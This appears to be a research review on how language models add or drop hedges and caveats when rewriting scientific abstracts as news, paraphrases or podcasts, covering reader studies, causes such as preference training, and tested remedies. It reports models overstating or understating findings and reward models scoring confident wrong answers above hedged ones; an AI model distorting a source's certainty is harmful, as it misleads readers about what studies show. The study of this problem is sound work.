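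Across all groups, readers rated past-tense statements 0.36 points narrower than generics and slightly more credible (by 0.05 points). This is encouraging for writers who worry that "reduced" sounds weaker than "reduces". But the change of tense lowered psychologists' ratings of breadth by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025), readers rated generic headlines as slightly more generalisable than headlines with "some", but no more so than past-tense headlines.

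Many of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralised seem to have changed only the tense, from past to present. Given these results, scientists may notice that change, but many lay readers probably would not. To tell laypeople that a finding has limits, a writer needs to state them, for example with "some patients" or "in adults over 70".

Peters and colleagues asked readers about the claim itself, and readers rated hedged statements 0.14 points less credible than generics. This is compatible with Jensen's result, which was about trust in people. A hedge is supposed to make readers less sure of a claim, and they can believe the claim less while trusting its author more.

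The wording of the hedge probably matters too. In each survey, two of the six hedged statements used "might" and four used "the study suggests". When participants chose the best way to report a finding, 64% preferred "This study suggests" and only 6% preferred the generic. Many disliked "might", and one objected that a claim with "might" "doesn't need any study at all". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, with the explanation that hedging "can dilute the message", while DeepSeek mostly chose "suggests", as people did.

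### Confident wording in chatbot answers

Experiments with chatbots come closer to measuring how people act on hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recorded how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question, depending on the phrase that opened the answer.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
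| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be chance. The gap between 4% and 68% is too large to be chance. Most people relied on the answer after "I would answer it's", a phrase that expresses no particular confidence, which suggests that people trust a model until it gives them a reason not to.

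Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges help readers make better decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong.

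First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Many hedges in papers are impersonal, as in "a possible association", so keeping them might affect readers less than the first-person results suggest.

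More confident language is not always more persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people in the United States to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. The responses expressed low, medium or high confidence, with little or much supporting detail.

Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Highly confident ones also shifted participants' slider ratings but were less likely to make them change sides. Participants more often moved away from the AI's position after low-confidence responses, frequently because they had misunderstood it. A heavily hedged conversion could therefore confuse readers about what a study found.

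Belem and colleagues simplify this experiment's result when they cite it as evidence that more confident output changes beliefs more strongly. They also cite *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a mainly conceptual paper that defines belief offloading as using outside resources, such as an AI system, to form, maintain or revise a belief. In the final stage it describes, the user holds the belief independently. By then, someone who heard on a podcast that coffee prevents falls might have no reason to return to the study and find its caveat, but the paper's definition doesn't show how often this happens.

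People also tend to overestimate how often models are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares the accuracy of models' answers with the models' internal confidence and with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was much larger for people than for models. On multiple-choice questions, people's error came mainly from overconfidence.

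All of these chatbot experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answer. When a model converts a paper into another genre, the hedges come from the researchers, and a reader may not know whether "may" expresses their doubt or the model's. The experiments show that people react to hedges from a machine, but the measured percentages can't be applied to news items or podcasts.

### Comprehension and learning

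Conversions can also help readers. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used ChatGPT to simplify three reports on lung cancer screening scans. One report found no sign of cancer, one was mixed and one was highly suspicious. According to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, 1,815 people recruited online read each original and then its simplified version. The simplified versions improved comprehension, reduced anxiety and made people more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of phoning their doctor the same day.

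These are real advantages for patients who see a report before they can discuss it with a doctor. But participants rated their own comprehension, and they all read the original first, so some of the improvement may come from reading about the same scan twice. They were also imagining themselves as patients, and a radiologist had checked the simplified versions, a check that ordinary chatbot users cannot count on.

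RSNA mentions no measure of how certain people became about the findings, so the fall in anxiety is hard to interpret. People may have worried less because they finally understood a harmless result, or because the simpler version sounded more reassuring than the radiologist intended. For the highly suspicious scan, less worry and more patience could be a bad outcome.

In *A Randomised Educational Study Comparing Reading and Podcast Based Learning* (2026), 122 nursing students at the University of Malta learned about preventing heart disease from either a podcast or its written transcript. Both groups did better on a 50-item knowledge test afterwards. The podcast group scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The two formats may teach equally well, but this result doesn't prove it.

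This study measured knowledge but apparently not certainty. Its design also could not reveal a lost hedge, because one group heard the podcast and the other read its transcript, so any hedge missing from one was missing from both. The study tested whether listening works as well as reading and did not compare the podcast with its source.

Stadler and colleagues planned a more relevant comparison, in which 60 doctors would read one cardiology article in full and hear a NotebookLM podcast about another. The doctors would take a test of ten multiple-choice questions on each article and fill in questionnaires on motivation, mental effort and how much they felt they had learned. None of these directly measures how sure the doctors are of a finding, and a doctor could correctly remember an article's conclusion but be too confident in it.

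### What a test of certainty would need

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to read the abstract, a model's conversion of it, or the same conversion with the lost hedges and caveats restored. The third group is essential because a conversion differs from an abstract in vocabulary, length and tone as well as certainty, so comparing only the first two groups wouldn't show the effect of the hedges. The two conversions should also be about the same length, since Bott and colleagues did not control for length.

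For the invented coffee study, the questions might look like this.

| Question | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that coffee drinkers over 70 fall less often than others of that age? | Too much certainty about the association |
| How likely is it that coffee itself prevents falls? | An association understood as a cause |
| How likely is it that the same is true of people in their thirties? | Wider scope |
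| How sure are the researchers that coffee prevents falls? | A wrong impression of the researchers' own certainty |

Participants should answer the first three questions both before and after reading, as Wu and colleagues' participants did, because some people will already believe that coffee is good for them. Asking all four again a week later would show whether people remember the claim but forget the hedge. The UCSF researchers could similarly ask people after each version how likely the scan is to show cancer, then compare the answers with a radiologist's estimate.

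The experiment would also need a standard for how certain readers ought to be. Readers may be right to believe a finding more strongly after reading a conversion, since a clear explanation of a large trial should convince people. Specialists who have read the full papers could set this standard by answering the same questions. The experiment should include both well-established and tentative findings, so that it can also detect conversions that make people doubt something they have good reason to believe.

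## Why hedges disappear and what helps to keep them

The reason models lose hedges affects which remedy makes sense, but counting lost hedges doesn't reveal that reason. A higher word limit would help if models drop hedges for lack of space, but it would do little if training is the cause. Belem and colleagues tested three possible causes on their own data. Evidence on a fourth, training on human preferences, comes from studies of question answering.

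### Lack of space

A hedge adds words without adding to the main claim, so it is easy to cut. Belem and colleagues checked this with a regression that predicted whether a rewrite sounded surer than its source, accounting for the change in length, the similarity in meaning and the model that wrote the text. Rewrites that were shorter relative to their source were more likely to sound surer (a coefficient of −0.96 for length). But at a given length, news versions were still more likely to sound surer than paraphrases (0.74). If this was a logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, the news prompt roughly doubled the odds that a rewrite would sound surer, compared with the paraphrase prompt.

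Among rewrites within one word of the source's length, 45% to 55% of the news versions from several models sounded more certain than the source. The average for all news versions was 39.7%, so there is no sign that keeping the length constant protected the hedges.

A sentence can lose its hedge and stay the same length, because a model can delete one word and add another. "Coffee may reduce falls" and "Coffee dramatically reduces falls" both have four words. The comparison shows that these sentences had room for a hedge and that the models often filled it with other words.

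Severe length limits remove hedges. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) studied the notes that AI agents store for later use, which a model first has to shorten. When the model had to shorten a single sentence, nothing disappeared, and the stored notes were longer than the originals (90 characters on average, up from 60). Kwon then made Claude Haiku 4.5 fit eight notes into 25 words. Of the claims with a hedge in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)", 21% kept it, 28% were stated as fact and 52% disappeared, so more than half of the surviving claims had lost their hedge.

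A journalist's sentence about a one-sentence finding is nowhere near that tight, though a one-sentence summary of a whole abstract may come closer.

### The habits of news writing

Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite often used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered" in their news versions. GPT-5.4 nano, which distorted certainty least often, mostly kept the scientists' "We find" and the original verb. Belem and colleagues noticed this pattern by reading examples and did not count the verbs.

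Their averages across the five models support the idea that the models imitate journalism. The share of rewrites that sounded surer was 26.7% for paraphrases and 39.7% for news. The share that sounded less sure hardly differed, at 23.9% and 24.6%. If the news task were simply harder, both kinds of error should have become more common.

Models could have picked up such habits from their training text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the frequency of words for certainty and doubt varies between domains, and concludes that models' wording probably reflects their training data and the context as well as their actual uncertainty. A model may have learned that hedges are common in journal articles and rare in newspapers, and may follow that pattern regardless of the source. Researchers could test this by asking a model to rewrite firm findings in a genre full of hedges, such as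 a radiology report. If convention is the cause, the findings should sound less certain in the rewrite.

News conventions cannot explain the changes in plain paraphrases, where half of the rewrites changed certainty although nobody had asked for a new audience.

### What the model already believes

Prior belief explains very little of how models distorted the scientific claims that Belem and colleagues studied. To test whether models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken claims they disagree with, the researchers asked the models about the claims and combined each model's position and certainty into one score. The correlation between this score and the direction and size of the change in the rewrite was about −0.1, where 0 means no relationship. Asking a model for its opinion is an imperfect way to measure belief, though, and this could hide a weak relationship.

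This is compatible with Zahraei and colleagues' finding that summaries were less faithful when the model would reject the claim, because that effect depended largely on the model having a firm position on the subject. The scientific claims in the belief test include one that farmland may help opossums to spread, and few models are likely to have a firm position on that. Prior belief may therefore matter when a source contradicts something well known, but much less for the new and tentative findings that most science news covers.

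### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually train it on examples of good answers, and after that on human preferences. In a common version of this last stage, people choose the better of two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the language model will learn to leave hedges out.

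*Relying on the Unreliable* found that versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than boosters before preference training, and more boosters than hedges afterwards. The researchers also had a public reward model score different openings to an answer about a country's capital. Openings with neither a hedge nor a booster averaged 4.03, those with a booster 0.82 and those with a hedge −1.86. Training on such scores would push a model more towards deleting hedges like "may" than towards adding boosters like "clearly".

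The difference was much smaller in the datasets of human choices used to train this reward model, where hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so people mildly disfavoured doubt but didn't favour extra certainty. Even this may partly reflect quality, because answers that include "I'm not sure" are often less useful.

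Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by giving reward models the same answer with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models, including the one from the earlier study and the top model in a current ranking. A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

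They also found a way to reduce the penalty without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers subtracted the average *h* for plain answers from the average for hedged ones, which gives a direction, *p*, that stands for hedging. They scaled *p* to length 1 and removed it from every answer:

*h*(corrected) = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

After the correction, the reward models scored plain wording higher on questions they had originally judged correctly, and hedged wording higher on questions they had judged wrongly. Fein and colleagues corrected only the reward models, so the result doesn't show whether a language model trained with them would keep more hedges.

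None of these studies tested rewriting, where the hedges come from the source's author rather than the model. Belem and colleagues therefore call the preference-training explanation a hypothesis. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect preference training, and suggest that ChatGPT-4.5 broadened fewer conclusions than other new models because it was still a research preview. This is weak evidence, because the finished Claude models broadened as few conclusions or fewer.

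Some recent models also don't fit a simple version of this explanation. GPT-5.4 made news versions less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, and GPT-6-astra added doubts when asked to revise paragraphs for peer review. OpenAI presumably trained both on some kind of preferences, so the effect must depend on which preferences a developer uses. A direct test would compare how one open model rewrites the same sentences before and after preference training. The earlier version would probably need a few worked examples in its prompt, because such models follow instructions poorly.

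### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Belem and colleagues added three to their scientific prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the share of rewrites with a change in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

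The news task raised the rate by almost 14 percentage points without the three instructions, and by less than two with them. The instructions therefore removed most of the genre's effect, but not the distortion that also occurs in paraphrases.

The first two instructions reduced overstatement and understatement of certainty in roughly equal proportion. Only the third stopped overstatement from being the more common error. With all three instructions, 19.4% of the paraphrases sounded surer than their source and 20.7% sounded less sure. These errors balance out on average, but someone who reads a single article may still get an overstated or understated finding.

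Part of the remaining 40% may be noise from the judge. The researchers never tried the third instruction alone, so it is unclear how much the other two contribute.

Du and colleagues tried a similar instruction on medical documents, telling three models to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. Without the instruction, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five uncertain statements into definite ones. The instruction reduced these changes but did not eliminate them.

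### When a request for accuracy makes things worse

Users who don't think about hedges may ask only for an accurate summary. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts. One was just a request for a summary. A systematic prompt included the instruction to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. An accuracy prompt included the instruction not to "introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows the number of the 100 medical summaries that contained a generalised conclusion minus the number of abstracts that did.

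| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall. Of the six models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the accuracy prompt.

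Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the accuracy prompt backfired, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant can't stop thinking of one. Summary length is another possible explanation. One generalised result was enough for a summary to count as generalised, so if the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, each had more chances to include one. The analysis didn't adjust for length.

The prompt also didn't mention what the researchers were measuring. Most people wouldn't call changing "was associated" to "is associated" inaccurate, so the instruction to avoid inaccuracies didn't clearly cover that change. This may be why the instruction that mentioned certainty worked better, although the two studies used different models, tasks and measures.

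Peters and Chin-Yee therefore suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. Nobody has tested this on their abstracts. It would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which depends heavily on tense, but the summaries might not be much better. "Every additional healthy choice significantly lowered the risk" is in the past tense and still presents an association as a cause. An instruction to preserve the study's population, duration and type of relationship (association or cause) would address more of the problem.

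### Warning the model about spin

Preserving the source's certainty doesn't help if the source itself exaggerates. Yun and colleagues tried three ways to make models less influenced by spin when rating how much a treatment would benefit patients. Without a warning, the gap between the models' ratings with and without spin was 3.38 points out of 10, compared with 0.71 for human experts.

- When the prompt stated correctly whether the abstract contained spin, the gap fell to 1.94 points.
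- When the prompt gave the model's own earlier verdict on this, the gap fell to 2.59.
- When the model had to look for spin and then rate the treatment within the same prompt, the gap fell to 1.14.

The third method is more effective than the first on these abstracts. It is also more useful in practice, because the first requires someone who already knows the answer.

The results were weaker on the second set of abstracts, which came from other medical specialties. The gap was 1.99 without a warning and 1.05 with correct labels. Using the models' own judgments made no difference (2.00), and having the models look for spin first helped less than it had on the first set.

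Checking for spin first can narrow the gap between a model's scores for abstracts with and without spin, but it can also lower both scores. For one pair of abstracts about detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, GPT-4o Mini originally gave scores of 7 with spin and 3 without. When it checked for spin first, the scores fell to 4 and 2. A model that rewrites abstracts after such a warning might also add doubt to sound results.

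These tests measured ratings, and Yun and colleagues did not apply the warnings to the plain-language versions that readers would see. The natural next test would have a model look for spin, rewrite the abstract and put any criticism in a separate disclaimer.

### The disagreement over temperature

Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most probable candidate, and at higher temperatures it more often chooses a less probable one.

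Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting the temperature to 0 for important summaries. In their data, this lowered the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. However, Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, compared with their usual setting of 1. Most of the extra changes made the text sound more certain.

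The different measures could explain this, because a sentence can pass one test and fail the other. Both sentences in the table are invented.

| Sentence | Scope and tense | Certainty compared with the coffee abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinking was clearly associated with fewer falls among these 412 adults. | Restricted | Higher |
| The study suggests a possible association between coffee and a lower risk of falling. | Generalised | About the same |

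A model at temperature 0 could therefore keep the past tense and the study's population more often but also lose more hedges. Both findings would then be right, and the best setting would depend on which error a user most wants to avoid.

The tasks also differed. A model asked for a summary can reuse the source's wording, so the most probable next word may often be the original one. The paraphrase prompt included an instruction not to copy phrases, so the most probable wording may instead be a stock phrase, and stock phrases such as "this study shows" tend to be firm. The two studies also used mostly different models and a different setting for comparison, and only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries were generated at temperature 0.

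Nobody appears to have scored the same texts on both measures. Doing so would take fairly little work, because both teams have published their data. The certainty judge could score the 400 summaries from temperature 0 and matching ones from 0.7. If the temperature 0 summaries keep more hedges as well as more past tenses, the disagreement doesn't come from the measures and probably comes from the tasks or models.

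Until then, neither result is a good basis for general advice about temperature. Many chatbots don't let users change it anyway.

### Detecting bad passages and rewriting them

Instructions are given before the model starts writing, but Dutta and colleagues developed a method that checks podcast scripts while a model is writing them. After each turn of the conversation, a detector tests whether the source document supports it. If it doesn't, the model must rewrite the turn using only facts from the document. The conversation then continues from the corrected turn, which should stop the other speaker from building on a mistake.

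To train the detector, the researchers prompted a large Llama model to write scripts with plausible details that were not in the source. The same model then scored each turn for faithfulness, which produced about 17,600 faithful and 9,400 unfaithful examples. The researchers trained a much smaller Llama model to distinguish the two. It reached an F1 of 79.9% on faithful turns but only 67.3% on unfaithful ones, so it makes a fair number of errors, either missing unfaithful turns or flagging faithful ones.

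All the models improved, but the gains were modest. The test used 20 documents from the same five fields as the training data and 20 from other areas, such as business practices. GPT-4o's average faithfulness rose from 4.2 to 4.4 out of 5 in the first group and from 4.0 to 4.4 in the second. Across the models, scores rose by about 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. A second judge from another developer confirmed that all the models improved. The rewriting can also lose some content, since the smallest model's coverage score fell from 3.8 to 3.5 in the first group.

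This method would probably miss many lost hedges. The detector was trained on scripts with added information, and changing "may prevent" to "prevents" adds none. It also can't flag a missing caveat. A version for hedges would need training examples in which only the certainty differs. Belem and colleagues have made about 1,600 such edits to scientific findings, half raising the certainty and half lowering it, which would be a reasonable start.

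Other automatic checks have a similar gap. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from a news summary, checks them and corrects errors with as little rewriting as possible. Its instructions for extracting claims draw attention to names, dates, numbers, events, locations and organisations, but not to hedges. If the system drops "may" when it extracts a claim, no later step can restore it. Minimal rewriting is still useful, because every extra change could alter how certain a claim sounds.

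### Putting the doubt in a labelled field

Kwon changed the source text instead of the model's instructions. Each of 60 claims appeared in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim and the other with separate lines for the claim, its source and its certainty. A model then shortened both forms under the same strict limits.

| Model | Doubt kept, in brackets | Doubt kept, in a labelled field |
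|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

With Haiku, the labelled version did better on 37 claims, worse on two, and the same on the rest. Kwon fixed the prediction before the Haiku test was repeated, and the repeat gave nearly the same difference. Making the bracketed note longer did not help, so the advantage doesn't come from extra words.

The notes were artificial and the limits extreme, and Haiku dropped the uncertainty in most cases even with labels. Kwon also relied mainly on Claude models to judge the results, although 50 hand-assigned labels showed the same direction. Nobody has tried labelled fields in a conversion to news or a podcast. But the idea fits the evidence on human journalists, who rarely added caveats but often repeated those that the press release stated explicitly.

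In a small pilot in the same study, Kwon had a model restore missing doubts in its notes before another step shortened them. The model changed eight of ten notes, but none of the final results improved, because the shortening removed the restored words. Repairs should therefore come after the last rewrite.

### Remedies that nobody has tested on rewriting

Belem and colleagues propose several stronger remedies but have not tried them. The simplest is to put worked examples in the prompt, each pairing a source sentence with a converted version that is equally certain. The examples should include firm findings as well as tentative ones, because a model could learn to hedge everything if every example contains "may".

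Another proposal is reranking, in which a model writes several versions of a sentence and a second program picks the one closest to the source in certainty. If 40% of versions change the certainty and the errors are independent, five versions would all be wrong about 1% of the time. The real rate would be higher, because some sentences are hard to rewrite and would go wrong repeatedly. The second program would also sometimes measure certainty incorrectly and pick the wrong version. Reranking needs versions that differ, so the model can't run at a temperature of 0.

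Developers could also train models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or penalise changes in certainty during preference training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to hedge their own answers when they are uncertain. That is a different skill and could interfere with conversion. A model trained to hedge according to its own uncertainty might add a hedge to a finding the authors stated firmly, or drop the authors' "may" because its own confidence is high. Training for conversion would have to reward keeping the source's level of certainty, whether the source is firm or hedged.

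### A checking procedure for the coffee study

Several of these ideas can be combined into a procedure that an editor could follow with or without a model's help. The example below uses the invented coffee study to illustrate the procedure, which has not been tested.

The editor starts from the abstract, lists each claim with its limits, and gives each limit its own column so that none can be dropped unnoticed.

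| Claim | Certainty | Who it covers | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coffee drinkers reported fewer falls over a year than non-drinkers. | Stated as observed | The 412 adults in the study, all over 70 | Difference between groups |
| B. Coffee goes with a lower risk of falling. | "suggests a possible association" | People over 70 | Association |
| C. The study cannot show cause. | Firm | Applies to B | Caveat that the conversion must keep |

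To convert the text, the model gets the abstract, this table and an instruction to preserve the certainty of each claim. Suppose it still produces the earlier podcast exchange, in which one host asks whether a second cup is "basically fall insurance" and the other answers "Exactly".

The editor links every statement in the podcast to a row of the table, then looks for rows with no match.

| In the podcast | Matches | What changed |
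|---|---|---|
| The coffee drinkers had fewer falls | A | "Reported" has become "had", a small change |
| A second cup is fall insurance, "exactly" | B | The association is now a cause, the doubt is gone and the claim covers a listener of any age |
| "Isn't that wonderful?" | Nothing | Added enthusiasm about a claim the study doesn't support |
| Nothing | C | The caveat is missing |

The question and the answer have to count as one statement, because "Exactly" makes no claim by itself. A check of single turns could miss a lost hedge.

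**A repair should change as little as possible.** The opening report can stay, perhaps with "said they had fewer falls", and so can the joke about insurance, because it is a question and a good one. Only the reply needs replacing: "Not so fast. The researchers see a possible link in people over 70, but they warn that their study can't show coffee is the reason." This restores the doubt, the age group and the caveat, and attributes the warning to the researchers.

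The editor then compares the repaired version with the abstract again, not with the previous draft.

If the editor or the model leaves claim C out of the first table, a podcast without a caveat will pass the rest of the procedure. For a short text, a person should write this table or at least check it.

False alarms are the other main risk. An early version of the model judge that Belem and colleagues built had an error rate of 13%. If a judge wrongly reported changes in claims at that rate, a conversion with ten claims would produce at least one false alarm about three times in four. Repairing all of them would add needless hedges to the text. It is safer to repair only clear differences and leave cases like "reported" and "had" to the editor.

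A fair test would compare the whole procedure with a one-sentence instruction to preserve the source's level of certainty, using the same source texts for both. It should count lost caveats and added doubts as well as inflated claims. The procedure takes much more work, so a small improvement might justify it for a radiology report but not for a social media post.
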